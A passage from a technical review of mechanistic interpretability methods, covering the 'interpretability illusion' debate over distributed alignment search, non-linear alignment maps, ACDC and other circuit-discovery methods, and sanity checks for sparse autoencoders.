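Makelov and colleagues also found directions in GPT-2 XL that make it complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". These too stopped working without the ignored part. A swap along such a direction has nearly the same effect as a small edit to the MLP's weights. This would explain why other researchers have been able to edit facts in layers that do not seem to store them.

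### Whether the structure is real

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, most of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They regard the directions as real structure because the swaps work through connections that the network has.

One can instead describe the copying network's hidden units by the directions (1, 1, 0)/√2, (1, −1, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1). These contribute x, −x and x to the output, so the first two contributions normally cancel. The swap changes only the first, so the output is 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. On this description, the network copies its input by two routes and cancels one of them. Makelov and colleagues concede that nothing in the mathematics of the toy network favours their own description. They reply that attention heads and MLPs in real networks do different kinds of work, so it makes sense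 to respect the boundaries between them. They also doubt that strong signals that cancel almost exactly are common.

Wu and colleagues also claim that the test of removing the ignored part would reject even the third unit. Removing this part from (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap with that vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. But swapping along a direction requires a vector of length 1, and this one is shorter. Once rescaled, it gives exactly 5, although Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the result worse. The mixed direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, because the output depends on only one combination of the three units and removing the ignored part always leaves that combination. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works.

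Wu and colleagues object to the experiment with names because they consider a swap that changes 4.2% of answers a failure. When they repeated the experiment, they got an IIA of about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream, so a researcher using IIA would have correctly looked in the residual stream. They distrust the measure based on preference because the preference can be roughly halved without changing the model's answer, as when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025.

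Makelov and colleagues use that measure because several components often contribute to one signal, and a component that supplies half of it may never change an answer by itself. Other results from Wu and colleagues support this reasoning. DAS reached an IIA of about 48% on the combined output of the attention heads in layer 8 but 0% on each head separately.

Wu and colleagues' criticism of the Eiffel Tower experiment is more convincing. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so it only had to produce one particular wrong answer. This criticism does not apply to the experiment with names, where the test sentences had new names, objects, places and wording.

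Makelov and colleagues are right that a successful swap does not show that the network normally uses the swapped direction. Wu and colleagues are also right that the swap reveals a fact about the network's weights, and that calling it illusory assumes a view about which description of the network is true. A dormant pathway is enough for someone who only wants to change the model's answers, but it can't explain why the model answered "Mary", since no ordinary sentence activates it.

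When the goal is explanation, Makelov and colleagues recommend using DAS in the residual stream and checking which components write to the direction and which read from it. The direction they found there had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction the name-copying heads are most sensitive to, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The attention heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as the source of the signal also wrote to the DAS direction.

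### Non-linear maps

R is a linear map, so DAS can find a variable only if the network represents it in a linear subspace. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) removes this restriction by replacing R with an invertible function φ, however complicated. The researcher computes φ(b) and φ(s), replaces some coordinates of φ(b) with those of φ(s), and applies φ⁻¹ to the result. The network then continues from this new activation.

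They prove that, for any program that solves the task, some φ achieves an IIA of 100%. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the program's variables.
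- The network solves the task.

The arithmetic example shows roughly why this works. Since every input has its own activation, φ can map the activation for "2*(3+5)=" to a vector with 8 in one coordinate, even if the network never adds 3 and 5. After the swap, this coordinate contains 3, and the inverse only has to map the new vector to some activation from which the network outputs 6. φ does the addition, and the network does little more than produce the answer.

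Sutter and colleagues also trained alignment maps, because a proof that such a function exists does not show that it can be learned from limited data. They used reversible neural networks of various sizes as φ and first repeated the object-matching task. IIA was close to perfect in every layer with non-linear maps, but fell considerably by the third layer with linear maps, which on its own might suggest that the variables were no longer there. The most complex map still exceeded 80% IIA on a network with random weights.

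Accuracy for the hypothesis that the network stores the identity of the first object stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, so training did not find the map that the theorem guarantees. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their φ.

They then tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the task with two names. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learn it. With a non-linear map, however, the IIA was nearly perfect for models of every size with random weights. After full training, the IIA was lower for the two smallest models, possibly because their activations had become too similar for φ to extract the necessary information. The largest model begins to do the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer φ aligned it almost perfectly with the program at every stage of training.

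These experiments go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. They show that φ can supply the ability to solve it when the network lacks that ability. Hewitt and Liang's probes with 1,000 hidden units, which learned random tags almost as well as real ones, had the same problem.

The theorem does not apply if the method is restricted to linear maps, but that restriction assumes that the network represents the variable linearly. In the largest Pythia model, the IIA of linear maps rose along with the model's own accuracy and approached 100% only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to take this as support for linear representations, but say they cannot justify the inference formally. The IIA of linear maps was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may learn part of the task.

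### Controls for learned interventions

One safeguard is to run the same search on a network with random weights. Geiger and colleagues did this with networks that performed at chance on the object-matching task. DAS could not raise the IIA in small networks, but it could once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. They present this as a check that DAS cannot build entirely new behaviour out of random structure, though the result for oversized layers suggests that it can partly do so.

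The comparison shows how high a score the search can reach on an untrained network. If the score is nearly perfect for both the random and the trained network, as with the Pythia models, the map is too powerful, and the researcher still doesn't know whether the trained model implements the program. A random network may also fail to expose a dormant pathway. The direction in GPT-2's MLP works because later layers have learned to use name position, so it would not work if those layers had random weights. Randomising only the component under study, as Makelov and colleagues did with the MLP, is more informative for this problem.

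Another safeguard is to test on inputs that differ from the training inputs in whatever the map could have memorised. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear map did well on unseen sentences when the training and test sets used the same names, but it had a low IIA when the test names were new.

But the direction in GPT-2's MLP had its 46.7% effect on sentences with new names and wording, so a dormant pathway can generalise too. Testing on new inputs also cannot distinguish hypotheses that make the same predictions for all of them. For example, the sum in brackets is always the sum of the last two numbers in problems of the form a*(b+c), so more problems of that form would not separate the two hypotheses. If the training pairs cover every relevant input, there are no unseen cases left to test.

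More recently, Grant and colleagues (2026) observed that interventions always cause some divergence from natural activations, and they developed a version of DAS that reduces it while still achieving the intended effects. This method seems well suited to dormant pathways, which by definition need values that no input produces.

However, distance alone is a poor guide to whether a divergence is harmful. In the copying network, all natural activations have the form (x, 0, x). The swap along the mixed direction gives (3, 2, 1), which is about 2.4 away from the nearest natural activation, (2, 0, 2). The swap of the third unit gives (1, 0, 5), which is about 2.8 away from the nearest one, (3, 0, 3). A researcher who rejected the swap with the larger divergence would reject the wrong one. The divergence of (1, 0, 5) is harmless because the output ignores the first unit, but a researcher can only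 see this by knowing how the rest of the network works.

Such a limit would not stop a sufficiently powerful non-linear map either. φ⁻¹ could make the network answer 6 by returning the natural activation for "1*(5+1)=", even though the network would not have computed 2·3.

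## Circuit discovery with ACDC and the inputs it compares

Unlike distributed alignment search, Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC) doesn't require a hypothesis about the steps between input and answer. It tests each connection inside the network by comparing two inputs, so its results depend on how the researcher pairs them.

### Removing one edge at a time

ACDC treats the network as a graph. In GPT-2 Small, the nodes are the input, 144 attention heads, 12 MLPs and the output. An edge runs from each component to every component in a later layer, because all later layers read from the residual stream. Researchers usually count a head's query, key and value inputs separately, which gives the graph about 32,000 edges. The queries and keys determine which words the head attends to, and the values determine what it copies from them.

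Patching an edge changes less than patching an activation. If head A's output feeds into heads B and C, a researcher can give B the output A produces on another prompt while C still receives the original. Circuit researchers usually call this other prompt the corrupted prompt.

The search starts from the complete graph:

1. Run the network on every prompt and its corrupted version, and save the activations.
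2. Go to the output node and take one edge that leads into it. Give this edge the value it has on the corrupted prompt. All edges removed so far carry corrupted values too.
3. Compare the output with that of the intact network. If the KL divergence between them has risen by less than a threshold τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise, restore it.
4. After testing every edge into a node, go to the next node, working back from the output to the input.

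If G is the intact network, H the current circuit and H′ the same circuit without the edge, ACDC removes the edge when

D(G‖H′) − D(G‖H) < τ

where D is the KL divergence, averaged over all prompts.

Take the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", with the corrupted version "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave an apple to". The following probabilities are invented. The intact network gives "Mary" 70%, "John" 10% and all other words together 20%. ACDC tests the edge from a name-copying head to the output, and the probabilities change to 50%, 20% and 30%. Treating the other words as one, the divergence is

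0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) = 0.085

With τ = 0.0575, ACDC keeps the edge. An edge from a head that mostly attends to punctuation changes the probabilities only to 68%, 10% and 22%. The divergence is 0.001, so ACDC removes that edge and measures the next one against the circuit without it.

The threshold limits how much each removal can increase the divergence, but thousands of small increases can add up. In one circuit, described below, the total divergence reached 1.2 with a threshold of 0.095.

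### Agreement with circuits found by hand

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on tasks where other researchers had already found circuits by hand. One task was to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where GPT-2 Small favours numbers above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which belonged to the circuit found by hand, and they included all five of its component types. But the version of that circuit used for comparison has 262 edges, so ACDC missed about three quarters of them.

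For sentences like the one about Mary and John, ACDC returned a circuit with nine attention heads after eight minutes on one graphics processor. All nine were among the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues had identified by hand. The circuit left out the "negative" heads, which lower the score of the right name. With a much lower threshold, ACDC kept 443 edges and found negative heads, along with several heads that nobody had documented for this task. The undocumented heads could be false positives or heads that Wang and colleagues had missed. Conmy and colleagues caution that circuits found by hand probably contain superfluous edges and lack important ones.

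In another task, a small model had to fill in the right argument name in a Python function's documentation. ACDC found a circuit with 34 edges that closely matched the 37-edge circuit found by hand. But on average, both circuits scored a wrong name above the right one, which the whole model did not do.

Conmy and colleagues also summarised the agreement over all thresholds as an AUROC, with the edges of the circuit found by hand as the positive examples:

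| Task | Corrupted prompts, KL divergence | Corrupted prompts, task-specific metric | Zeros, KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python documentation | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.906 |
| Numbers above 17 | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.701 |
| Mary and John | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.539 |

The 68-edge circuit came from a run with the task-specific metric. At one threshold this metric gave a circuit with no wrong edges, but its AUROC for that task, which covers the whole range of thresholds, is only 0.461. Replacing activations with zeros did worse than using corrupted inputs on all three tasks. However, it perfectly recovered the circuits of two tiny networks with known algorithms, while corrupted inputs reached AUROCs of only 0.679 and 0.200.

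In the Mary and John example, the task-specific metric is the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". Removing a negative head raises this difference, so when ACDC is maximising the difference, it discards such heads. Some of the resulting circuits had a difference of more than 15, compared with about 4 for the whole model. These circuits show which components favour the right answer, whereas the KL divergence also measures the effect of components that reduce the difference.

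ACDC automates only the search for a circuit. Researchers still have to choose the task, prompt pairs, metric and threshold, and decide how finely to divide the network. In the Python task, one attention head has different functions at two token positions, but the graph had a single node for that head, so it could not separate the two functions.

### How the corrupted prompt changes the question

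As with the carried one in addition, a swap has no effect if both prompts give an edge the same value, so ACDC removes the edge even if the task depends on it. The choice of corrupted prompt therefore determines which information the circuit can contain. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", a researcher could choose any of these:

| Corrupted prompt | What differs | What the remaining edges can carry |
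|---|---|---|
| When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave an apple to | Names and repetition | Which names occur, and which one occurs twice |
| When Alice and Bob went to the store, Bob gave an apple to | Names | Which names occur |
| When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to | The giver | Which name occurs twice |
| When Mary and John went to the park, John gave an apple to | The place | Where they went, which hardly affects the answer |

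Conmy and colleagues used the first kind. With the second, a head that encodes only that the second name is the repeated one has the same output on both prompts, so ACDC removes its edges from the circuit. With the third, all activations before the giver's name are identical on both prompts, because GPT-2 processes text from left to right. All three circuits are valid, but each explains how the model responds to a different change in the prompt.

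This happened in the tiny networks with known algorithms. Their components rely on the position of each item in a list, and positions are the same in every input of a given length. Conmy and colleagues had to randomise the position information in the corrupted inputs, because otherwise ACDC found none of the components that depended only on position.

*CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the contrast text matters for a different kind of circuit, whose nodes are SAE latents. An edge connects two latents in successive examined layers if both are active on the same prompt and their directions are similar. The method keeps up to 30 edges that occur more often in prompts showing a behaviour than in contrasting prompts. It then averages the directions of the connected latents in each layer to get steering vectors that reduce the behaviour.

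They kept the target prompts fixed and changed only the contrasting ones. The table compares each new circuit with the original. Edge overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of edges the two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The last column shows how much steering lowered the probability of the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Contrasting prompts | Edge overlap | Cosine between steering vectors | Reduction |
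|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Original | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.167 |
| Toxicity | New sample of the same kind | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.191 |
| Toxicity | Wikipedia articles | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.170 |
| Toxicity | General web text | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.118 |
| Sycophancy | Original | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.070 |
| Sycophancy | New sample of the same kind | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.014 |
| Sycophancy | Wikipedia articles | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.000 |
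| Sycophancy | General web text | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.000 |

For toxicity, using web text as the contrast changed almost all of the selected edges, but the steering vectors stayed fairly similar and still worked. For sycophancy, using unrelated text made the method useless. Saadatinia and colleagues attribute this to format, because the sycophancy prompts are multiple-choice questions and ordinary text is not. An edge that responds to the multiple-choice format might occur in every target prompt. If the contrasting prompts have the same format, the edge occurs in all of them too and scores 1 − 1 = 0. If the contrast is Wikipedia articles, the edge scores 1 − 0 = 1 and displaces edges related to sycophancy.

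Format cannot fully explain the drop, because a new sample of the same kind also reduced the effect from 0.070 to 0.014. Randomly redividing the original prompts left the effect at 0.073. These circuits come from counting how often latents are active together, without patching, so the numbers do not apply to ACDC. However, both methods ignore whatever the two sets of prompts have in common.

### Gradients, masks and transcoders

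ACDC has to run the network again for every edge it tests. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all edges at once from two forward passes and one backward pass. If a is the value an edge carries on the original prompt, a′ its value on the corrupted prompt and F the output metric, the estimated effect of patching is

(a′ − a)·∂F/∂a

The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest effects. The method needs the same pairs and metric as ACDC, but it assumes that F is linear between the two values.

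Suppose F = min(a, 1), where a is the value the edge carries, and a is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching lowers F from 1 to 0. But the gradient of F at a = 3 is 0, so the estimated effect is also 0. A variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient at several points between the corrupted and original inputs. The gradient is 1 for the first third of the way and 0 for the rest, so its average is 1/3 and the estimate is −3 · 1/3 = −1, which is correct.

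Even EAP-IG can miss edges that work only in combination, because it scores each edge separately. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with ACDC on a copying task in Pythia models with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For circuits of the same size, accuracy was 2–15% with EAP-IG and 88–96% with ACDC.

Learned masks evaluate all connections together. Each connection gets a number m between 0 and 1 and carries

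m·a + (1 − m)·a′

Gradient descent adjusts all the masks to keep the output close to that of the intact network, while a penalty pushes as many masks as possible towards 0. The researcher then rounds each mask to 0 or 1. This version needs pairs. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Edge Pruning method can use average activations for a′ instead. Another method, DiscoGP, uses zeros for a′ and trains the masks so that the masked network produces the right answers, so it needs labels instead of pairs.

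A learned mask, like a learned subspace, may fit structure unrelated to the task. Conmy and colleagues ran several methods on a network with scrambled weights. Masks still reproduced some of the network's output, especially when zeros replaced the removed activations. This suggests that learning a mask is somewhat more likely than ACDC to find circuits that do not exist.

Attribution graphs don't need a second prompt. Researchers first train transcoders, which resemble SAEs but compute an MLP's output from its input through a few active latents. They then replace the MLPs with the transcoders and hold each head's attention fixed at its values for one prompt. After a few more simplifications, one active latent's influence on another is its activation multiplied by the strength of their connection. For example, a latent with activation 3 and a connection of strength 0.4 contributes 1.2 to the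 next latent's input. Finally, the researchers pick an output word, trace the contributions back to the input and drop the small ones.

Without a corrupted prompt, features that both prompts would share don't cancel out, so a graph for "Mary" may include latents for English grammar or shopping that help predict any name. The researcher can remove many of them by tracing the difference between the scores of "Mary" and "John", which reintroduces a contrast at the output. The graph also describes the network with transcoders in place of its MLPs, so it can be misleading where a transcoder computes the wrong result.

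| Method | Needs prompt pairs? | Reference for a connection's effect | Other choices by the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Yes, unless zeros replace activations | Its value on the corrupted prompt | Metric, threshold |
| Attribution patching | Yes, in its usual form | Its value on the corrupted prompt, with the effect estimated from gradients | Metric, number of edges |
| Learned masks | Depends on the version | Corrupted value, average or zero | Metric or right answers, strength of the penalty |
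| Attribution graph | No | An inactive latent | Transcoders, output word, cut-off |

### Whether different circuits mean different mechanisms

ACDC's result can depend on the order in which it tests edges. Suppose two heads both copy "Mary" to the output and either alone is enough. Removing one raises the divergence by 0.03, and removing the second raises it by another 0.57 (these numbers are invented). With a threshold of 0.0575, ACDC removes whichever head it tests first and keeps the other, so a researcher would report only one of the two.

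Conmy and colleagues had noticed an effect of order in one experiment. Chen and colleagues tested it on the two-name task by changing only the order of the heads within each layer of GPT-2 Small. The circuits averaged 353 edges, with 174 appearing in every run and 608 in at least one. With zeros in place of corrupted values, the circuits averaged 2,195 edges, with 302 in every run and 6,951 in at least one. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so this variation gives no information about the task.

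Attribution patching has no such order, but its circuits changed when Chen and colleagues changed only the names in the prompts. The similarity of Edge Pruning's circuits across random starts depended on the metric. When it was trained to match the model's entire output distribution, the two least similar circuits had an overlap of 34%. When it was trained only to give the right name, the lowest overlap was 6%.

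#### The case for a shared mechanism

Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that such circuits may differ in structure and still carry out the same computation. In their task, the model must copy a word from earlier in the prompt, for instance answering "D" after "A B C D … A B C". They sorted words into four bands by frequency in the training data, added a mixed condition, and ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

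Most of the variation between the circuits found for rare and common words has nothing to do with word frequency. In the model with 1.4 billion parameters, circuits for different word-frequency bands had an average overlap of 36.6%, but circuits from new samples of the same band had an overlap of only 38.5%.

The researchers then took the edges that appeared in all five conditions and added the edges found in only one. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points in the condition where ACDC had found the added edges, and by 73 points in the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by 1 point. In all but the smallest model, the edges present in at least three conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. Results for subject–verb agreement were similar.

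These tests could have detected a difference if there had been one. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small networks to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. They confirmed by direct ablation that the two rules relied on different components. In these networks, the circuits differed in function as well as in structure.

Such comparisons also depend on which connections the test leaves intact. Many studies keep all outgoing connections of every component in a circuit, including those that the search removed. In the largest Pythia model, the edges common to all conditions alone reached about 12% accuracy, and keeping the extra connections raised it by 85 percentage points. A circuit can therefore look nearly complete when most of its measured accuracy depends on connections outside it.

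Some of the evidence for a shared mechanism is weaker. Bayat Makou and colleagues swapped the whole activation at the last token between prompts from different bands, and the model nearly always gave the answer to the prompt that the activation came from. But in late layers, this activation may already contain the answer, regardless of how the model computed it. In the largest model, circuits for common words were only 72% accurate on rare words, while circuits for rare words were 92% accurate on common ones. The researchers attribute this difference to the rare-word circuits being larger, and the pattern did not recur for subject–verb agreement.

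#### Circuits built to be different

Chen and colleagues conclude the opposite, that a model can perform one task through several distinct mechanisms. They ran DiscoGP twice on the task with two names and penalised the second run for reusing edges from the first. Both circuits answered every question correctly with all other edges set to zero. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared 96, an overlap of 4.1%. Chen and colleagues call this close to chance, though two random circuits of these sizes would share only about 46 edges.

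The intact model probably does not contain two independent mechanisms. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, roughly what guessing would give, even though 93% of the second circuit's edges remained. Either the 96 edges that the circuits share are essential, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the network is inactive.

Chen and colleagues also found a circuit of three edges that was right 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input through the first MLP to head 7 in layer 10, and then to the output. That head is one of the negative heads, which normally lower the score of the right name. The circuit leaves out the inputs that determine where the head attends, so the head presumably attends to all words equally. If it lowers the score of every name it attends to, the score of "John" drops twice as much as that of "Mary" because "John" occurs twice,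 which leaves "Mary" with the higher score. If so, the circuit solves the task by a route that the intact model does not use, much like the dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues found with distributed alignment search.

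## Sparse autoencoders and where human judgement enters them

Unlike the methods described so far, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained only on activations. It learns to reconstruct each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary. Researchers hope these directions will include features that the network uses but nobody thought to look for.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE's encoder turns an activation x into a vector z with one number per latent, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from z:

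z = f(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent, and z determines how much of each direction goes into the sum. In the original design, training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

averaged over many activations. The first term measures the error in the rebuilt activation. The second, called the L1 penalty, pushes most of the numbers in z to zero. Researchers usually fix the length of each decoder column at 1, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty for free by halving z and doubling the columns.

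The main variants differ in the function f:

- ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and relies on the penalty to make z sparse.
- TopK keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty.
- JumpReLU sets a number to zero unless it exceeds a threshold, which training learns separately for each latent.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on 2,304-dimensional activations from the language model Gemma 2 2B. They used 500 million tokens to train each SAE, and about 160 latents were active at a time in the main comparison.

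### Why sparsity can favour combinations

The loss has no term for human concepts, and optimizing for sparsity can favour latents that don't match them. Without noise, the toy example has only four activations: (1, 3) for praise of a film, (−1, 3) for a complaint about a film, (1, −3) for praise of a restaurant, and (−1, −3) for a complaint about a restaurant. We can compare two dictionaries, each with four latents.

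One dictionary has separate directions for praise (1, 0), complaint (−1, 0), films (0, 1) and restaurants (0, −1). It rebuilds (1, 3) from 1 unit of praise and 3 units of films, so two latents are active, with a total magnitude of 4. The other dictionary has one latent for each combination, such as (1, 3)/√10 for praise of a film. It rebuilds (1, 3) with a single latent of magnitude √10 ≈ 3.16.

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly, so they differ only in the penalty, which is lower for the combinations. A TopK SAE with k = 1 would also have to use the combinations, because one latent from the separate dictionary can represent the topic or the sentiment but not both. With k = 2, its loss would be zero with either dictionary.

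The sparsity penalty is generally lower when a single latent represents a combination of properties, because a straight line to a point is shorter than a route along separate directions. But with 20 independent yes-or-no properties, representing every combination would take over a million latents, compared with 40 for separate directions. An SAE therefore has room for only some combinations, and the width of its dictionary helps determine which ones.

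A dictionary that is too narrow causes a different problem by mixing concepts in one latent. Suppose the SAE has only two latents, and sentiment and topic agree in 90% of reviews, as before. Latents for "film, praise" and "restaurant, complaint" reconstruct those 90% exactly, and their mean squared error over all reviews is 0.36. Latents for "film" and "restaurant" omit the sentiment of every review and have an error of 1. Minimising the error therefore favours latents that mix sentiment with topic, much as the difference in means did, even though the SAE is trained without labels.

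*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes a related effect observed in real SAEs called feature splitting, in which several more specific latents in a larger SAE replace one latent of a smaller SAE. For example, a latent for films might split into one for praised films and one for criticised films.

In feature absorption, a specific latent takes over part of a general latent's role. An SAE may have a latent for words that start with L and another for "lion", and the general latent may stay inactive at "lion". The penalty can explain this too. Suppose the activation at "lion" is (1, 1), where the first coordinate represents the initial L and the second represents everything else about the word. Two latents, one for each coordinate, reconstruct this activation with a total magnitude of 2, while a single "lion" latent along (1,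 1)/√2 reconstructs it with a magnitude of 1.41. A researcher who used the general latent as a detector would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't represent the first letter of "lion".

### Choices before and after training

The researcher has to choose the training text, the width of the dictionary and the sparsity level. The loss is of limited help because widening the dictionary or allowing more active latents generally improves reconstruction. The researcher therefore has to decide how much reconstruction accuracy to give up for a dictionary that people can read.

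Once a sparse autoencoder is trained, a language model usually describes each latent based on the passages that activate it most strongly. Korznikov and colleagues used GPT-4o mini for this, then had it use each description to guess which of 100 other passages activated the latent. Half of the passages did, and the latent's interpretability score is the share of correct guesses. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimates that describing 1.5 million latents of GPT-2 with its own version of this procedure would cost $1,300 using Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. It also reports that language models' descriptions are similar to those written by humans.

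A description can be far too broad and still score well, because the inactive passages are random. If a latent responds only to French legal texts, the description "French text" will separate those texts almost perfectly from random English passages. A low score is also hard to interpret, because the latent may be perfectly interpretable but badly described. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* therefore proposes tests that don't require a description.

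Finally, a researcher interested in a particular concept has to find a latent for it. In sparse probing, a common test of SAEs, the researcher compares each latent's mean activation on examples with and without the concept, keeps the latent with the largest difference, and trains a small probe on it. Korznikov and colleagues describe this as a test of whether SAEs isolate concepts "without explicit supervision". The SAE is trained without labels, but the researcher uses labels to choose which latent to test.

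#### Does supervision creep in?

Christopher Potts argued in 2026 that human judgement inevitably enters the training of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). If an SAE doesn't find the features researchers expect, they change the set-up and train again, moving step by step towards a result they had in mind. Potts calls this an informal kind of supervised learning. Choosing the training text can have a similar effect. He cites a 2024 study by Makelov and colleagues, in which SAEs trained on text from a particular task did better on tests of that task than general-purpose SAEs.

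Potts also doubts that SAEs allow free exploration. A dictionary has a fixed number of latents, and nobody has shown that training reliably finds the most general or most common concepts. A concept missing from the dictionary may still be present in the network, and the only way to find out with SAEs is to train another one, which takes a lot of compute. Potts co-invented DAS and AxBench and so has a stake in the dispute, but these arguments don't depend on it.

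A defender of SAEs can reply that choosing a latent after training is different from fitting a direction to labels. Choosing one of 73,728 latents adds at most about 16 bits of information, and all the latents existed before anyone looked at a label. Training a probe on the same activations adjusts 2,304 weights to fit the labels. If a latent nonetheless matches a concept closely, the researcher learns something about the activations that a well-fitted probe would not show. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) use a supervised procedure to choose and label latents for steering only after the SAE has been trained.

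The reply is sound for a single choice from a finished dictionary. It is weaker if the researcher retrains the SAE until a suitable latent appears, or learns a mask over all the latents, as Mueller and colleagues did. Even a single chosen latent can match the labels by luck. If 73,728 latents were each active at random on half of all texts, about 72 would match the labels of ten texts perfectly. Researchers can guard against this by testing the chosen latent on labelled examples they didn't use to choose it.

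### SAEs on networks with random weights

SAEs trained on an untrained network should score badly if a high interpretability score means that an SAE has found something the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They then trained SAEs on the activations and had a language model describe 100 latents from each SAE. They scored each description by how well the model could use it to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage had really activated the latent.

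For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred. This suggests why the random networks did so well. If a network represents "delight" by the same vector at each occurrence, an SAE can learn a latent for that word even if the vector is random, and that latent is easy to describe correctly as "the word 'delight'".

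In random networks, however, the latents tended to respond to only one or a few different tokens at every depth. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract properties. The interpretability score does not measure this difference, so Heap and colleagues recommend measuring abstractness directly and routinely comparing SAEs with ones trained on random networks.

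They don't claim that SAEs find nothing real. A random network still does some simple computation, such as keeping different words apart, and an SAE may describe that computation faithfully. The gap between trained and random networks was wider for small Pythia models, and earlier studies of a one-layer language model and of networks trained on chess found clear differences.

### Dictionaries with random parts

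Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known. The features were 3,200 random directions, and each activation was a vector of 100 numbers that combined about 20 of them. Each SAE was given the correct width and sparsity level. The most common features could be around 20,000 times as frequent as the rarest. Three of the four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance in the activations but recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common.

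TopK was the exception, recovering 43%. When all features were equally common, it recovered 99.9%. BatchTopK, which applies the same limit to a whole batch of activations instead of to each one, found only 3 of the 3,200 features in that case. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well with a dictionary that is almost entirely wrong, even when another SAE design can find a correct one.

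Nobody knows the right features for real activations, so the researchers compared ordinary SAEs with three partly random versions. The first has fixed random decoder directions. The second trains the decoder directions but keeps each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The third has fixed random encoder directions, so chance largely determines when each latent is active. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs on one layer of Gemma 2 2B.

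| Measure | Fully trained | Decoder kept near random | Decoder fixed at random | Encoder fixed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing with one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

For causal editing, researchers transfer some latent values from one input to another, for instance from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The random baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability, and fully trained SAEs scored 0.90.

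Korznikov and colleagues somewhat overstate their result when they conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs. The main scores they report for the baselines, 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for editing, come from different baselines, and neither does well on every measure. The fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

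The baselines are also only partly random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a real feature, because it could be 0.8 times a random vector plus 0.6 times a perpendicular feature vector. In both versions with a restricted decoder, the encoder is trained without restrictions. The interpretability score depends only on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, so it's unsurprising that these versions produce latents people can describe. With a random encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

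The random encoder's result on sparse probing is harder to dismiss. Its best latent scored 0.64, compared with 0.50 for guessing, even though training had not chosen what the encoder responds to. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with a concept by chance. Researchers then use labels to pick out those latents, so part of the score measures the selection rather than the SAE. Causal editing has the same weakness, because researchers train a mask to decide which latents to transfer.

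Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They suggest that anyone proposing a new design should show that it clearly outperforms such baselines.

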